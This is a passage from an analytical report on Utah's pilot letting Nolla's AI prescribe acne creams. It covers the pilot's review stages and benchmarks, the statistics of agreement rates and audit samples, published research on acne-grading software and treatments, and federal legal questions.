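Nolla's 95% target is lower than the one for Legion's psychiatric renewals. Legion's AI must agree with clinicians more than 98% of the time over its first 250 requests and reach 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. A lower target is reasonable for acne because several creams may suit the same patient and two good dermatologists would often choose differently, while a renewal is close to a yes-or-no question. The number of cases is harder to defend. Doctors will check roughly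 half as many cases for Nolla as for Legion before they switch to checking only a sample, even though Nolla's AI makes a broader judgement.

### Where the accounts differ

Reports of the later stages disagree about how many people they cover and how often doctors review the cases.

| Account | Size of stage two | Review in stage two | Review in stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health, quoted by ABC News | Up to 500 patients | Every case, at least weekly | 10% sample, monthly |
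| The Office | No number given | Weekly | At least 10%, monthly |
| Fadul, speaking to KSL | The next 500 or so patients | After issue | Less rigorous |
| ASCO AI in Oncology | 500 patients | Daily | A sample, weekly |
| Sunil | The first 500 prescriptions | After issue | A sample |

The company and the Office are the best authorities on the timing of reviews, because both negotiated the protocol and their accounts match. *ASCO AI in Oncology* also reports that only one physician approves each prescription in stage one, while the company and the Office both say two. Its account of the timing may still be partly right, because "at least weekly" is a minimum and daily reviews would meet it.

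The size of stage two is less certain. Before doctors move to sampling, the AI will issue prescriptions directly to at most 400 people if the stage's 500 patients include the first 100, or to about 500 if they don't. Fadul, a member of the physician team that oversees the pilot, refers to "the next approximately 500", which suggests the higher number. The company's "up to 500" fits either reading. Nolla has not announced a minimum number of patients for the stage, so if few people signed up, the company might be able to complete its eight weeks and ask to move on with far fewer than 500.

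Sunil counts prescriptions instead of patients, which would make a bigger difference. Someone whose cream irritates their skin might get a second prescription within weeks, so 500 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 500 people. The company, Fadul and *ASCO AI in Oncology* all count patients, and they are probably right.

### Reports, audits and the power to stop

Nolla must send the state monthly safety summaries and quarterly operational reports. According to the Office, these track the rate of agreement with physicians, hard stops, the share of patients the software refers to a human, and complaints. The Office will therefore learn the referral rate, which Nolla has not made public. Boyd made the requirements sound lighter to KSL, saying "They just submit to us things like the number of patients that they've served", along with any outcomes.

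The figures come from the company, which has an interest in their being favourable. The Utah Code requires the Office to audit each company regularly while its agreement is in force, and the Office says it verifies the key numbers. It also says that outside auditing firms and academic health organisations examine the AI's decisions, with patients' identities removed, and test whether the safety rules can be broken.

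If a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure occurs, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours. The AI can then no longer issue prescriptions directly, and doctors go back to reviewing everything. The Office can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and Nolla would have no right to continue.

Whatever the agreement says, Nolla saves money when the AI doesn't refer a case, because it charges patients a monthly subscription and has to pay a clinician for each referral. The Office's assurance that it writes its agreements so that "a company gains nothing by escalating less" is therefore doubtful. The monthly and quarterly reports matter partly because a falling referral rate could mean that the software has improved or that the company is cutting costs.

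The contracts are public, so anyone can look up which measures a company has to report to the Office, but seeing the results may take a public records request. The Office sometimes volunteers information. About three months after Doctronic's tool went live, the Utah Department of Commerce posted an update saying that the company had sent two monthly reports, in "substantial compliance" with its contract. The Office and Doctronic had agreed to focus on core safety measures first and add economic and public health outcomes later. An update on Nolla on the same schedule would come in early January 2027.

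### Dates and current status

The pilot almost certainly began on 5 October 2026. Under the contract, the twelve-month term starts on the day Nolla makes the AI available to customers and notifies the Office in writing. KSL reported on 6 October that the pilot had begun that Monday, the 5th. ASCO AI in Oncology put the launch in September but gave an end date of 5 October 2027, and a twelve-month term ending then must have started in early October. The parties may have signed in September, which would explain the earlier date.

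Doctronic had less favourable terms than Nolla, which could take as long as it needed to prepare without losing time. Doctronic's twelve months began on the day the parties signed, according to the Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), so any preparation after that used up part of the year.

As of early December 2026, the pilot is in stage one or stage two. Stage one lasts at least four weeks, so stage two could not have begun before 2 November. Stage two lasts at least eight weeks, so stage three can't begin before 28 December. Neither Nolla nor the Office appears to have announced a move to stage two. The state's list of pilots isn't meant to show their stages either. The Office says it gives each pilot's signing date, term and relief, with a link to the agreement. Unless the app tells them, patients who sign up now can't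 easily tell whether two doctors will approve the prescription first or one will look at it up to a week later.

If Nolla moved through the stages as fast as the rules allow, stage three would take up about nine of the twelve months. The Office may grant up to two one-year extensions at Nolla's request, so the pilot could last until October 2029. Nolla has to make its first request by early September 2027, and the Office must answer before the first term ends. The Office will probably make that decision before it has to give legislators its findings from the first year. Its annual report to them is due by the end of November, so the 2026 report was due eight weeks into the pilot, and the next is due almost two months after the first term ends.

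## The company's performance figures and what the pilot can measure

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence. When Nolla's pilot opened, the public evidence on how well its AI prescribes was mostly the company's claim, reported by ASCO AI in Oncology, that licensed clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. This is a physician agreement rate, the share of the AI's treatment decisions that a reviewing physician accepts, although "clinicians" could also include nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

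### What is missing from the 96% figure

The launch coverage gives the percentage but not the number of cases it is based on. It doesn't identify the clinicians or mention whether they saw the AI's recommendation before reaching their own decisions. None of the reports refers to a published study.

A percentage from a small sample can be far from the true rate. If the clinicians accepted 48 of 50 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be from 87% to 99%. If they accepted 9,600 of 10,000, it would be within half a percentage point of 96%. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested "10,000 plus cases" before the launch, so the sample may well have been large, but he didn't say that the 96% came from those cases.

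It is also unclear where 10,000 acne cases would have come from. In September 2025 General Catalyst said Nolla had hundreds of Norwegian acne patients. The American service may have supplied the rest in its first year, or the company may have used photographs from elsewhere or counted several scans of the same person as separate cases.

Nolla has also advertised the size of its training data. At the time of the American launch, Athletech News reported that the company had trained its technology on more than one million dermatology cases across 1,600 conditions. These figures don't measure how well the model performs, and a fair test would need cases that weren't in the training data. The range of conditions is mildly reassuring about diagnosis, since any list of 1,600 skin conditions should include rosacea, but Nolla hasn't said whether Nolla Derm uses the same model.

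The clinicians were probably Nolla's own, since Nolla's clinicians reviewed its treatment plans in 2025. The company could have calculated the 96% by counting how often they approved the software's draft plans. People who check a computer's suggestions tend to accept them, especially when busy, which psychologists call automation bias. A clinician who would have chosen tretinoin may approve adapalene because it is good enough. If the clinicians had written their own prescriptions first, the AI would almost certainly have scored lower, because two dermatologists often choose different creams for the same patient.

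### Why agreement isn't the same as being right

Most people who download an acne app have acne, so even a crude program could score well. As an invented example, say 970 of 1,000 users have ordinary acne and 30 have rosacea or another condition that looks like acne. A program that ignored the photographs, diagnosed everyone with acne and prescribed adapalene and benzoyl peroxide would get the diagnosis right 97% of the time. Clinicians might approve nearly all of the prescriptions for the 970 users with acne, because the combination is a standard treatment. But the program would misdiagnose all 30 users who needed to be told they didn't have acne.

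Nolla's software is surely better than this, but an overall percentage can't show it. The percentage may also leave out the hardest cases, because if the software refers a difficult patient to a human, it makes no treatment recommendation for a clinician to reject.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether it is a minor one over the strength of a gel or one over a retinoid for a pregnant patient. In Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, an analysis compared the AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians and graded the incidents by danger to the patient. The grades ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the health law firm Hooper Lundy. This grading is more useful than Doctronic's claim, reported by Deseret News (2026), that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Nolla could grade the disagreements in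 its remaining 4% in the same way.

A correct prescription may not help the patient. If Dana, the invented patient, gets a suitable gel but throws it away in the second week because her skin is peeling, her case still counts as an agreement. The first stage of the pilot can also end before the creams have had time to work, so the Office may not know whether most of the patients got better when it decides whether the AI can prescribe without prior approval.

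### What 95% agreement in 100 patients can show

The pilot's target for moving between stages is 95% agreement, slightly below what Nolla says it has already achieved. A hundred patients are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If physicians accept 95 of 100 decisions, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to 98%.

The interval is a range of true rates that would make the observed result unsurprising. Someone who tosses a fair coin 100 times will often get 45 or 55 heads, and in the same way an AI whose recommendations physicians accept 92% of the time in the long run will sometimes get 95 acceptances in a batch of 100. Statisticians design these intervals so that about 95 in 100 of them contain the true rate. The Wilson version suits small samples with percentages close to 100, where the simplest textbook formula can give impossible values above 100%. Its formula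 is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.95), n is the number of decisions (100), and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The formula gives 93.3%, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. With 475 acceptances out of 500, the range narrows to 93–97%.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that an AI of a given quality would pass. The table assumes that the pilot counts exactly 100 decisions, each independent of the others.

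| Share of decisions physicians would accept in the long run | Chance of at least 95 acceptances in 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 92% | 18% |
| 94% | 44% |
| 96% | 79% |
| 98% | 98% |

The target would therefore usually stop an AI that physicians would overrule one time in ten, but it can't reliably distinguish a true rate of 94% from one of 96%. An AI with a true rate of 96% would fail about one time in five by chance. The Office says a pilot that misses a benchmark can't advance, so chance could hold back a good system as well as let through a mediocre one.

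### What a second physician adds

In the first stage two physicians review each prescription, which makes a bad one less likely to get through. If each physician independently overlooked one bad prescription in five, both would overlook only one in 25. In practice they will tend to overlook the same ones, because both work from the same photographs and answers.

Nolla says the physicians review "independently", which should keep them from deferring to each other. Either could still defer to the AI, because both are reviewing its prescription.

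Having two physicians also makes disagreements with the AI easier to interpret. If both reject the same prescriptions, the AI is probably making real mistakes, but if most of the rejected prescriptions are rejected by only one of them, the choice was probably a matter of personal preference. To show which is the case, Nolla would have to report each physician's decisions separately.

In the quoted terms, the company also doesn't say how it combines two reviews into one agreement rate. If each physician accepts 96% of prescriptions, both will accept between 92% and 96%, depending on how much their rejections overlap. At 92%, the AI would probably miss the 95% target if Nolla counted only prescriptions both physicians accepted, but it would probably pass if Nolla averaged their rates.

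### What zero serious adverse events can show

The pilot must also have no serious adverse events before it moves on. Statisticians interpret a count of zero with a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of patients to estimate the highest true rate reasonably compatible with seeing no events. For 100 patients, this is 3%. If 3% of patients really came to serious harm, the chance of seeing no cases among 100 patients would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%. For 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%.

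These limits are far too loose for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm whoever prescribes them. If a good doctor's patients had one serious event per 10,000 (an invented rate) and an AI made such events ten times as common, the AI would still have about a 90% chance of treating 100 patients without one, and about a 61% chance of treating 500 without one.

A clean record in the first stage would also reflect the work of the two physicians who approve each prescription. The second stage is the first chance to see what happens when the AI prescribes without prior approval.

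The launch coverage doesn't include Nolla's definition of "serious". In drug research, the word usually covers death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. Under that definition, a patient with rosacea whose face burned for a week on tretinoin would not count, and a patient whose severe acne left scars while the AI treated it as moderate probably wouldn't either. These are the harms that an AI prescribing acne creams is most likely to cause.

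### What a 10% sample can miss

In the final stage, physicians review a 10% sample of prescriptions each month. If they choose the sample at random, each wrong prescription has a 90% chance of being left out. With three wrong prescriptions in a month, the chance that the sample misses all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. It would take 29 wrong prescriptions in a month for the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the physician would still have to recognise it as wrong.

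If three prescriptions a month were wrong, the chance of at least one appearing in a sample would rise to about 94% over nine months. But patients would have used the wrong creams in the meantime, and finding one bad case in nine months would give only a rough idea of how many others there were.

The sample's precision depends more on the number of cases in it than on the percentage reviewed. If the AI issues 300 prescriptions in a month, a physician reviews 10% of them, or 30. If all 30 are fine, the error rate could still be up to about 10%, by the rule of three. At 3,000 prescriptions a month, the physician would review 300, and if all were fine, the limit would fall to about 1%.

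ABC News reported that physicians separately review every escalation and side effect, so the 73% applies only to mistakes that lead to neither. A patient with rosacea who reports burning will get a review whether or not the sample includes them. So should a patient whose acne doesn't improve, if a weekly check-in leads to a referral. The patients least likely to be reviewed are those who decide the cream is useless, stop answering and cancel the subscription. Unless Nolla contacts people who leave, it won't know whether they recovered, gave up or went to a doctor with a worse problem.

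### The missing comparison group

In a letter to the state's medical board about Doctronic, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) described each of its agreements as "a controlled test" of safety and governance practices. "Controlled" here means that the state supervises the test. A controlled trial in medicine compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who don't. Neither Nolla nor the Office has announced such a comparison for the acne pilot.

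Without a comparison group, it would be hard to credit good results to the AI. Acne comes and goes, and people tend to seek treatment when it is at its worst, so many would look better three months later whatever they did. In trials of acne drugs, even patients who get a cream with no active ingredient usually improve somewhat. The creams that Nolla prescribes also work when a nurse practitioner chooses them.

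If 60% of the pilot's patients had much clearer skin after 12 weeks, that result alone would not show whether the AI prescribes as well as a doctor. A doctor might have helped 70%, or the weekly check-ins might have caused most of the improvement by keeping people on their medicine. Some patients might have done just as well with adapalene and benzoyl peroxide bought at a supermarket.

### Results by December 2026

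Neither Nolla nor the Office appears to have released results from the pilot as of early December 2026, and no outside evaluation seems to have been published. The news coverage dates from the October launch. The Office should have received at least one of Nolla's monthly safety summaries by early December. The Office's annual report to legislators was due before many patients could have finished a first course of treatment.

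Doctronic's pilot, which started earlier, gives some idea of what the state may eventually publish. The Department of Commerce said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. It also cited anecdotal feedback about benefits such as round-the-clock service and support in several languages. But the department told the medical board that a physician was still reviewing every Doctronic refill in the spring of 2026, so a clean record from that period is weak evidence of how safely the AI works alone. A similar statement about Nolla's first 100 patients would have the same weakness.

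### What a better study would record

A stronger test would randomly assign patients to the AI or to a human clinician, with the same list of creams, price and weekly check-ins. The two groups would then differ only in who chose the treatment. After 12 weeks, dermatologists would grade photographs of each patient's face without knowing which group the patient was in. The main result would be the share of patients in each group whose skin was clear or almost clear.

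Such a trial needn't be much bigger than the pilot, whose first two stages cover 500 or 600 people. Suppose clinicians get 40% of patients to clear or almost clear skin, and the researchers want to rule out that the AI's rate is more than ten percentage points lower. If the AI is in fact equally good, a trial with about 380 patients in each group, or 760 in total, would have an 80% chance of ruling that out.

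The study would also need to record outcomes that an agreement rate leaves out.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | A dermatologist examines a random group of patients in person |
| Missed reasons to avoid a drug | Researchers compare the questionnaire with medical and pharmacy records, and ask about pregnancy at each check-in |
| Irritation and giving up | Researchers follow everyone who started, including people who cancel |
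| New scars | Dermatologists compare photographs from the start with others taken six and twelve months later |
| Work saved | The company logs referrals and the minutes that clinicians spend on each patient |
| Fairness | Researchers report every result separately for lighter and darker skin |

Utah has shown interest in several of these. MeriTalk SLG reported that the state planned to measure patients' access, satisfaction and adherence (whether they keep taking their medicine), as well as safety, workflow and cost, for Doctronic. The state later postponed the economic and public health measures. Slides from the State of Utah list long-term models for regulating medical AI that it wants help evaluating, including evidence from "structured, monitored trials". They also mention checks for bias and for drift, a change in a model's performance over time. Nolla's contract already lets the company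 share de-identified patient data for "statistical validation" with auditors the Office has vetted, so outside dermatologists could grade the photographs without a new agreement.

Rare mistakes would need a separate test, because 100 real patients might include only two or three with rosacea. Researchers could run the software on a few hundred photographs and questionnaires from people whose diagnosis a dermatologist had already confirmed, including many with rosacea, infected follicles or steroid rashes. They could count how often it prescribed an acne cream to someone who didn't have acne.

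The easiest improvement would be to have physicians write down their own diagnosis and prescription before seeing the AI's. Nolla already has physicians look at every case in the first two stages, so this would add only a minute or two of work per patient, and it would make the agreement rate much more convincing.

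## Research on judging acne from photographs and treating it remotely

None of the research below tests Nolla Derm. But other researchers have tested similar software, and dermatologists have compared acne creams for decades and have tried treating patients remotely. Their results help show how sound it is to judge acne from phone pictures and to choose a cream without an examination, which are the app's two main steps.

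### How dermatologists grade acne, and how often they disagree

A doctor using the Investigator's Global Assessment, the scale behind Utah's severity cut-off, forms an overall impression of the face. Other scales rely on counting, such as the Hayashi scale, which grades acne by the number of papules and pustules on one side of the face: up to 5 is mild, 6 to 20 moderate, 21 to 50 severe and more than 50 very severe. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Grading of Acne Vulgaris* (Traini, Palmisano and colleagues, 2025) reviews 29 studies of acne software and compares the two approaches. Counting is slower and leaves out the size and distribution of the spots, while an overall impression depends more on who is assessing.

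Dermatologists disagree even when they count acne spots. *LENS-GRF* (Shahriar, Mridha and Islam, 2026) tested software on a dataset in which three dermatologists had marked the spots on photographs of the same 148 people. One marked an average of 22 spots per picture and another marked 13. These totals include every kind of spot on any part of the face, so they aren't Hayashi counts, but on the Hayashi scale 22 would be severe acne and 13 would be moderate.

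Shahriar and colleagues also checked ACNE04, a public collection of 1,457 graded photographs that many researchers use to train and test acne software. They found 15 pairs of identical files split between different parts of the collection, such as one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. In five of those pairs, the copies had different severity grades, and four of the five disagreements were between moderate and severe.

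This limits how accurate any software can appear, because researchers score it against dermatologists' grades. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues (2023), which Traini and colleagues summarise, software matched the reference grade 91% of the time, and three dermatologists matched it 93%, 87% and 75% of the time. By that standard, software that is right nine times in ten grades about as well as a specialist. (Nolla's 96% is for agreement on treatment, which can easily be higher, since patients with neighbouring grades often get the same cream.)

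### How accurately software grades acne

A recent study from Japan reached a similar figure on the scale that Utah uses. Watanabe, Iinuma and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Acne Severity Classification Using Standardized Facial Images of Japanese Patients*, trained a model on their own hospital's photographs, which dermatologists had graded from 0 to 4. The model matched the dermatologists' grade on 90% of the 60 photographs held back from training. With so few photographs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%. The model recognised all 16 faces with grade 4 acne, the group that Nolla's software must turn away.

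The 90% result is encouraging but only a rough estimate. The test conditions were about as easy as they could be. The hospital used professional cameras with fixed lighting and distance, and the researchers did not test the model on patients from anywhere else. They don't mention putting all of a patient's photographs in either the training set or the test set, so the model may have trained on some of the faces it later graded. The paper's summary says the model caught every grade 3 case, but its results table gives 88.9%, which is impossible with the 14 photographs in that group.

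Shahriar and colleagues trained their three-part software on ACNE04. One part grades the whole face, another detects individual spots, and the third determines how much the spots should change that grade. The software correctly graded 81% of 292 ACNE04 photographs held back from training. In a much harder test, they ran it without retraining on photographs of 200 people from another collection, each photographed from the front and both sides.

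The software's accuracy fell to 35%. Giving every patient the most common of the four grades would have scored 32.5%, and a simpler model that analysed only the whole face scored 42.5%. Among the 148 people whose photographs the three dermatologists had marked, the software put about 95 in the second-mildest grade. It correctly graded only 2 of the 25 people with the most severe acne.

Part of the fall comes from a change of scale. The ACNE04 grades follow Hayashi's counting rule, while the second collection uses the Pillsbury scale, so a sensible grade on one can be wrong on the other. The researchers couldn't separate this effect from the effect of unfamiliar pictures. When they gave the software the dermatologists' own markings in place of the spots it had found, accuracy rose only to between 43% and 48%, so missed spots were at most part of the problem.

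Adapting the software to the new collection helps, but scores remain lower than on ACNE04. Traini and colleagues list two earlier models that their developers had trained or adjusted for both collections. The models scored 85% and 86% on ACNE04, and 59% and 68% on the new collection.

| Study | Photographs for the main test | Who set the correct answer | Accuracy | Accuracy on another clinic's patients |
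|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 60, from one Japanese hospital | Dermatologists, using the Investigator's Global Assessment | 90% | Not tested |
| Shahriar and colleagues | 292, from ACNE04 | Dermatologists, using a scale related to Hayashi's | 81% | 35%, on a different scale |

Nolla's software may get fewer than two patients in three wrong, despite these results. Unlike academic researchers, Nolla gets all its pictures through its own app, from patients following the same instructions. If it trained and tested its model on such pictures, using the scale in its agreement with Utah, the model may work well on new patients there. But a model can be more than twice as accurate on its developer's own pictures as on someone else's, so Nolla would have to publish a test on new patients before anyone could rely on its grading.

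All 29 studies in the review used existing pictures, and only seven used photographs that patients had taken with their own phones. Traini and colleagues, who reviewed research up to March 2025, found no study of acne software in everyday care. The most varied set of phone pictures came from Seité and colleagues (2019), who collected 5,972 images of 1,072 patients in countries including France, South Africa, China and India. Their software gave the right grade 68% of the time.

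A phone photograph contains enough information for a person to grade acne. When dermatologists graded photographs that patients took on their own phones, the results mostly matched in-person grades, with "strong or excellent agreement" across several measures, according to Dermatology Times' *Technology proves better than human eye in acne assessment*. The software is therefore more likely to be the weak point than the camera. However, *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (2026) notes that lighting, distance, pose and the phone's operating system can bias grades from both people and machines. Nolla's guided scan can standardise the pose but cannot control the lighting in a patient's home.

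Nolla can't make up for a bad scan by asking patients in the questionnaire how severe their acne is. *Comparing self-reported and physician-assessed acne severity* (2026), which used photographs supplied by consumers, reports a correlation of only 0.22 between patients' ratings and physicians', where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

### Telling acne from conditions that look like it

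Nearly all of these studies began with people already known to have acne. Of the 29 in the review, only one tested whether software could tell if acne was present. A model that grades acne very well can therefore still assign an acne score to a rosacea patient with high confidence.

The most relevant test of diagnosis used a general chatbot. Researchers at Semmelweis University in Budapest showed photographs of acne and rosacea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, and asked it for the most likely diagnosis. It recognised all the rosacea and about 91% of the acne, according to the university's *ChatGPT diagnoses most common skin conditions with nearly 100% accuracy* (2025). It never mistook rosacea for acne, which is a good sign because that error would matter most in Nolla's pilot. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash offered a diagnosis for only 21% of the pictures.

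The university wrote that GPT-4o identified "91 out of 100 cases" of acne, but the test included only 33 acne photographs, of which it identified 30. It also identified all 10 photographs of rosacea, though with so few pictures its true error rate could still be about one in four. A clinical photographer took the pictures, and GPT-4o wasn't tested on any other condition. Today's models would probably do at least as well on the same photographs. András Bánvölgyi, one of the researchers, said patients still needed to see a dermatologist to confirm the diagnosis and prescribe medicine.

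Some of the evidence that distinguishes acne from rosacea doesn't appear in a photograph. *Risk factors for acne vulgaris among rosacea patients*, a 2026 study from China, lists the criteria its dermatologists applied in person. The main sign of rosacea is lasting redness on the cheeks, often with flushing that comes and goes. One scan can't show whether redness lasts, though a questionnaire could cover this. The two diseases can also occur together, in which case a diagnosis of acne alone is correct but leaves the rosacea untreated.

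Perioral dermatitis is a rash of small bumps on the upper lip and chin and in the folds beside the nose. It mostly affects women between 20 and 40, who are likely to make up much of the pilot. Steroid creams can cause a very similar rash. *An Attempt to Establish the Consensus Regarding the Diagnosis, Classification, and Treatment* (2026) reports that Japanese specialists who met to agree on definitions found the differences between these conditions and rosacea among the hardest points to discuss. Folliculitis, an inflammation of the hair follicles, has several causes, including bacteria and a yeast that lives on the skin.

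| Condition | Clues that it isn't ordinary acne | What a scan could miss | What an acne cream might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosacea | Lasting redness, flushing, no blackheads | Whether the redness comes and goes | Azelaic acid may help, but a retinoid may burn |
| Perioral dermatitis | Small bumps around the mouth, no blackheads | Recent use of a steroid cream | A retinoid may irritate it |
| Yeast folliculitis | Itchy bumps, all much the same size | The itch, and the yeast itself | An antibiotic such as clindamycin may make it worse |
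| Facial eczema | Dry, itchy, scaly patches | The itch and the fine scale | Most acne creams dry the skin further |

*Facial Atopic Dermatitis Treated with Chitosan*, an October 2026 paper on eczema, recommends that doctors consider examining the skin under magnification and sending a sample to a laboratory when a facial rash is hard to diagnose. Nolla's app can't do either, and neither can a telehealth doctor who works from photographs. The doctor can ask further questions, but software would have to recognise conditions that look alike and pass on doubtful cases.

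### Performance across skin tones

Dermatology software has a history of working less well on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested several models on pictures they had collected to include a range of skin tones, and the models did worse on dark skin. Training the models further on these pictures narrowed the gap. Groh and colleagues (2024) found that dermatologists and general doctors were also less accurate on pictures of dark skin. Advice from an AI made both groups more accurate overall, but it widened the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin for the general doctors.

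Newer acne studies have not settled whether the problem persists, mainly because few report results by skin tone. Of the 16 studies in the review that gave patients' ethnicity, 15 mostly covered East Asian people. Traini and colleagues expect models trained on data from these patients to do worse on other groups. The review's count casts doubt on the claim Watanabe and colleagues use to justify their Japanese model, that most acne software was trained on white patients.

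Watanabe and colleagues also describe how a model could fail on unfamiliar skin. When a spot heals, it can leave a red or brown mark that lasts for months, and brown marks are more common on darker skin. A model trained on few images of these marks may count them as active spots. It would then rate the acne as too severe and might send the patient to a clinician unnecessarily, or keep renewing a cream after the acne had cleared. A model could also miss active spots on dark skin, where redness is harder to see.

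Larger projects have left the same gap. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that a recent study of an AI tool for identifying skin conditions, by a group including Sayres, did not account for skin tone. Utah's pilot probably won't fill the gap soon, because most people in the state are white and the first 100 patients may include too few with dark skin for a useful accuracy figure.

### How well the creams work

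The evidence for the medicines is far stronger than the evidence for the software. *Guidelines of care for the management of acne vulgaris* (Reynolds, Yeung and colleagues, 2024), the American Academy of Dermatology's current guideline, is based on a systematic review. It strongly recommends benzoyl peroxide, topical retinoids and topical antibiotics, and gives weaker, conditional recommendations to azelaic acid, clascoterone and salicylic acid. A strong recommendation generally means that most patients should be offered the treatment, and a conditional one means that the choice depends more on the patient.

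The guideline also endorses the usual practice of combining creams and advises against prescribing a topical antibiotic alone, according to epocrates' *AAD releases updated guidelines for the management of acne* (2024). If none of Nolla's preapproved pathways contains the antibiotic clindamycin by itself, the AI can't prescribe it that way.

Even the strongly recommended creams may not clear most people's skin. The table gives rounded results from manufacturers' trials, whose main measure was the share of patients with clear or almost clear skin after 12 weeks. The first three rows come from a single trial.

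| Treatment | Clear or almost clear | With an inactive cream or gel |
|---|---|---|
| Adapalene and benzoyl peroxide | 30% | 11% |
| Benzoyl peroxide alone | 22% | 11% |
| Adapalene alone | 20% | 11% |
| Clascoterone | 18–20% | 7–9% |
| Adapalene, benzoyl peroxide and clindamycin in one gel | 50% | 21–25% |

The trials differed in their patients and inactive gels, so it is risky to compare the last two rows with the others. Within the first trial, where the comparison is fair, adapalene and benzoyl peroxide worked almost equally well, and getting both helped about another one in ten patients. So an AI that reliably gives a standard combination to people with ordinary acne will do nearly as well as one that tries to choose the best single cream. Personalising treatment can add little, at least at the start.

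Even with the combination, about 70% of patients did not reach clear or almost clear skin, although many of them improved. Someone has to decide what these patients should try next, and some need an oral drug that the AI can't prescribe.

These creams often irritate the skin, but the irritation seldom does lasting harm. Benzoyl peroxide raises a separate concern because it can break down into benzene, which causes cancer. According to MDedge's *Inside the 2024 AAD Acne Guidelines* (2024), a dermatologist who helped write the guideline discussed a controversial report on this at the Academy's 2024 meeting. The FDA later tested 95 products and found little or no benzene in more than 90% of them, and a few companies recalled their products.

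Doctors generally regard azelaic acid, benzoyl peroxide and topical clindamycin as acceptable in pregnancy. The American label for tazarotene rules out its use in pregnancy. The evidence on tretinoin and adapalene is less clear. Very little of either enters the blood, and studies of women who used topical retinoids early in pregnancy have found no clear rise in birth defects, but the studies are too small to exclude a modest one. Treating a patient whose pregnancy was missed in the pilot would therefore probably not harm the baby.

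### Choosing and supervising treatment from a distance

At least one randomised trial has tested software that chooses a skin treatment, though the treatments were cosmetics. Ghazanfar, Al-Mousawi and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of a Machine Learning-Enabled Skincare Recommendation for Mild-to-Moderate Acne Vulgaris*, tested an algorithm from NØIE, a Danish skincare company that employed some of the researchers. Patients filled in an online survey covering 31 features of their skin. Half then received a cleanser and cream the algorithm picked from NØIE's range, and the other half chose their own products from any brand. After eight weeks, two outside dermatologists graded photographs without knowing who was in which group.

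Among the 68 patients in the analysis, the average severity grade fell by 0.32 in the group whose products the algorithm chose and by 0.09 in the group that chose its own. Only the first change was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish a difference between the groups, because they would have to be compared directly. A bigger problem for judging the algorithm is that one group used NØIE's products and the other mostly didn't, so better products could explain the result even if the algorithm had picked among them at random. The researchers also excluded 14 people who hadn't followed the instructions, more of them from the group that chose its own products.

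Remote acne care with human doctors has a longer record. In a trial that Medical Xpress (2010) reported, dermatologists followed up patients with mild to moderate acne either online or at four office visits. Among the 121 who finished, the number of inflamed spots fell by an average of 6.7 in the online group and 9.4 in the office group. The researchers judged the outcomes equivalent, and patients were about equally satisfied. Dermatologists spent four to five minutes on each patient in both groups, so the online visits saved time for patients but not for doctors. That helps to explain why a company would want software to make the decision.

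Heidemeyer, Bodle and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in Switzerland in *Randomized Open-Label Trial Comparing Teledermatology vs. Face-to-Face Consultation*. They planned to enroll only 24 patients, aged 18 to 28, according to the trial's registration on Veeva, *Teledermatology vs face-to-face visits in the follow-up of patients with acne*. Both groups reportedly improved by similar amounts over six months, but a trial this small could easily miss a difference that mattered to patients.

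Both trials tested follow-up, which resembles renewing a prescription more than issuing a first one. *Comparing acne follow-up*, a study from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, looked at first consultations using the records of acne patients aged 18 to 35. Only 13% of those whom a dermatologist first assessed remotely came back within 90 days, compared with 31% of those first seen in person. Patients weren't assigned at random, and those who chose a remote visit may have had milder acne or less time. But if remote care does make patients less likely to return, Nolla's weekly check-ins address that weakness, provided that patients answer them.

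Research best supports the treatment Nolla offers, which is standard creams for patients who do have mild or moderate acne, with a human available when the creams fail. Grading acne from phone pictures is plausible, since dermatologists can do it and software sometimes matches them, but the published models have often failed on unfamiliar patients. Research gives the least support to letting software decide, without a doctor's check, that a new patient has acne and nothing else. The Utah pilot differs from the remote care that researchers have already tested because it lets software make that decision.

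## Objections from doctors and lawyers

Three days after the launch, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said in ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. Utah can therefore let software diagnose acne under state law, but that leaves open whether the app is a medical device, whether it needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the pilot began, and whether software may prescribe an acne cream at all.

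Gerke raised these questions but did not answer them. The federal statutes are fairly clear on the device question and much less clear on the prescribing question.

### Is the app a medical device?

On a plain reading of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, Nolla Derm is a medical device. The Act defines a device as a product, which can be software, that its maker intends to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and that doesn't work chemically, as a drug does. The FDA works out the maker's intention largely from its advertising, and Nolla advertises that its app "will prescribe effective acne treatment". Utah authorised the app to diagnose acne as well.

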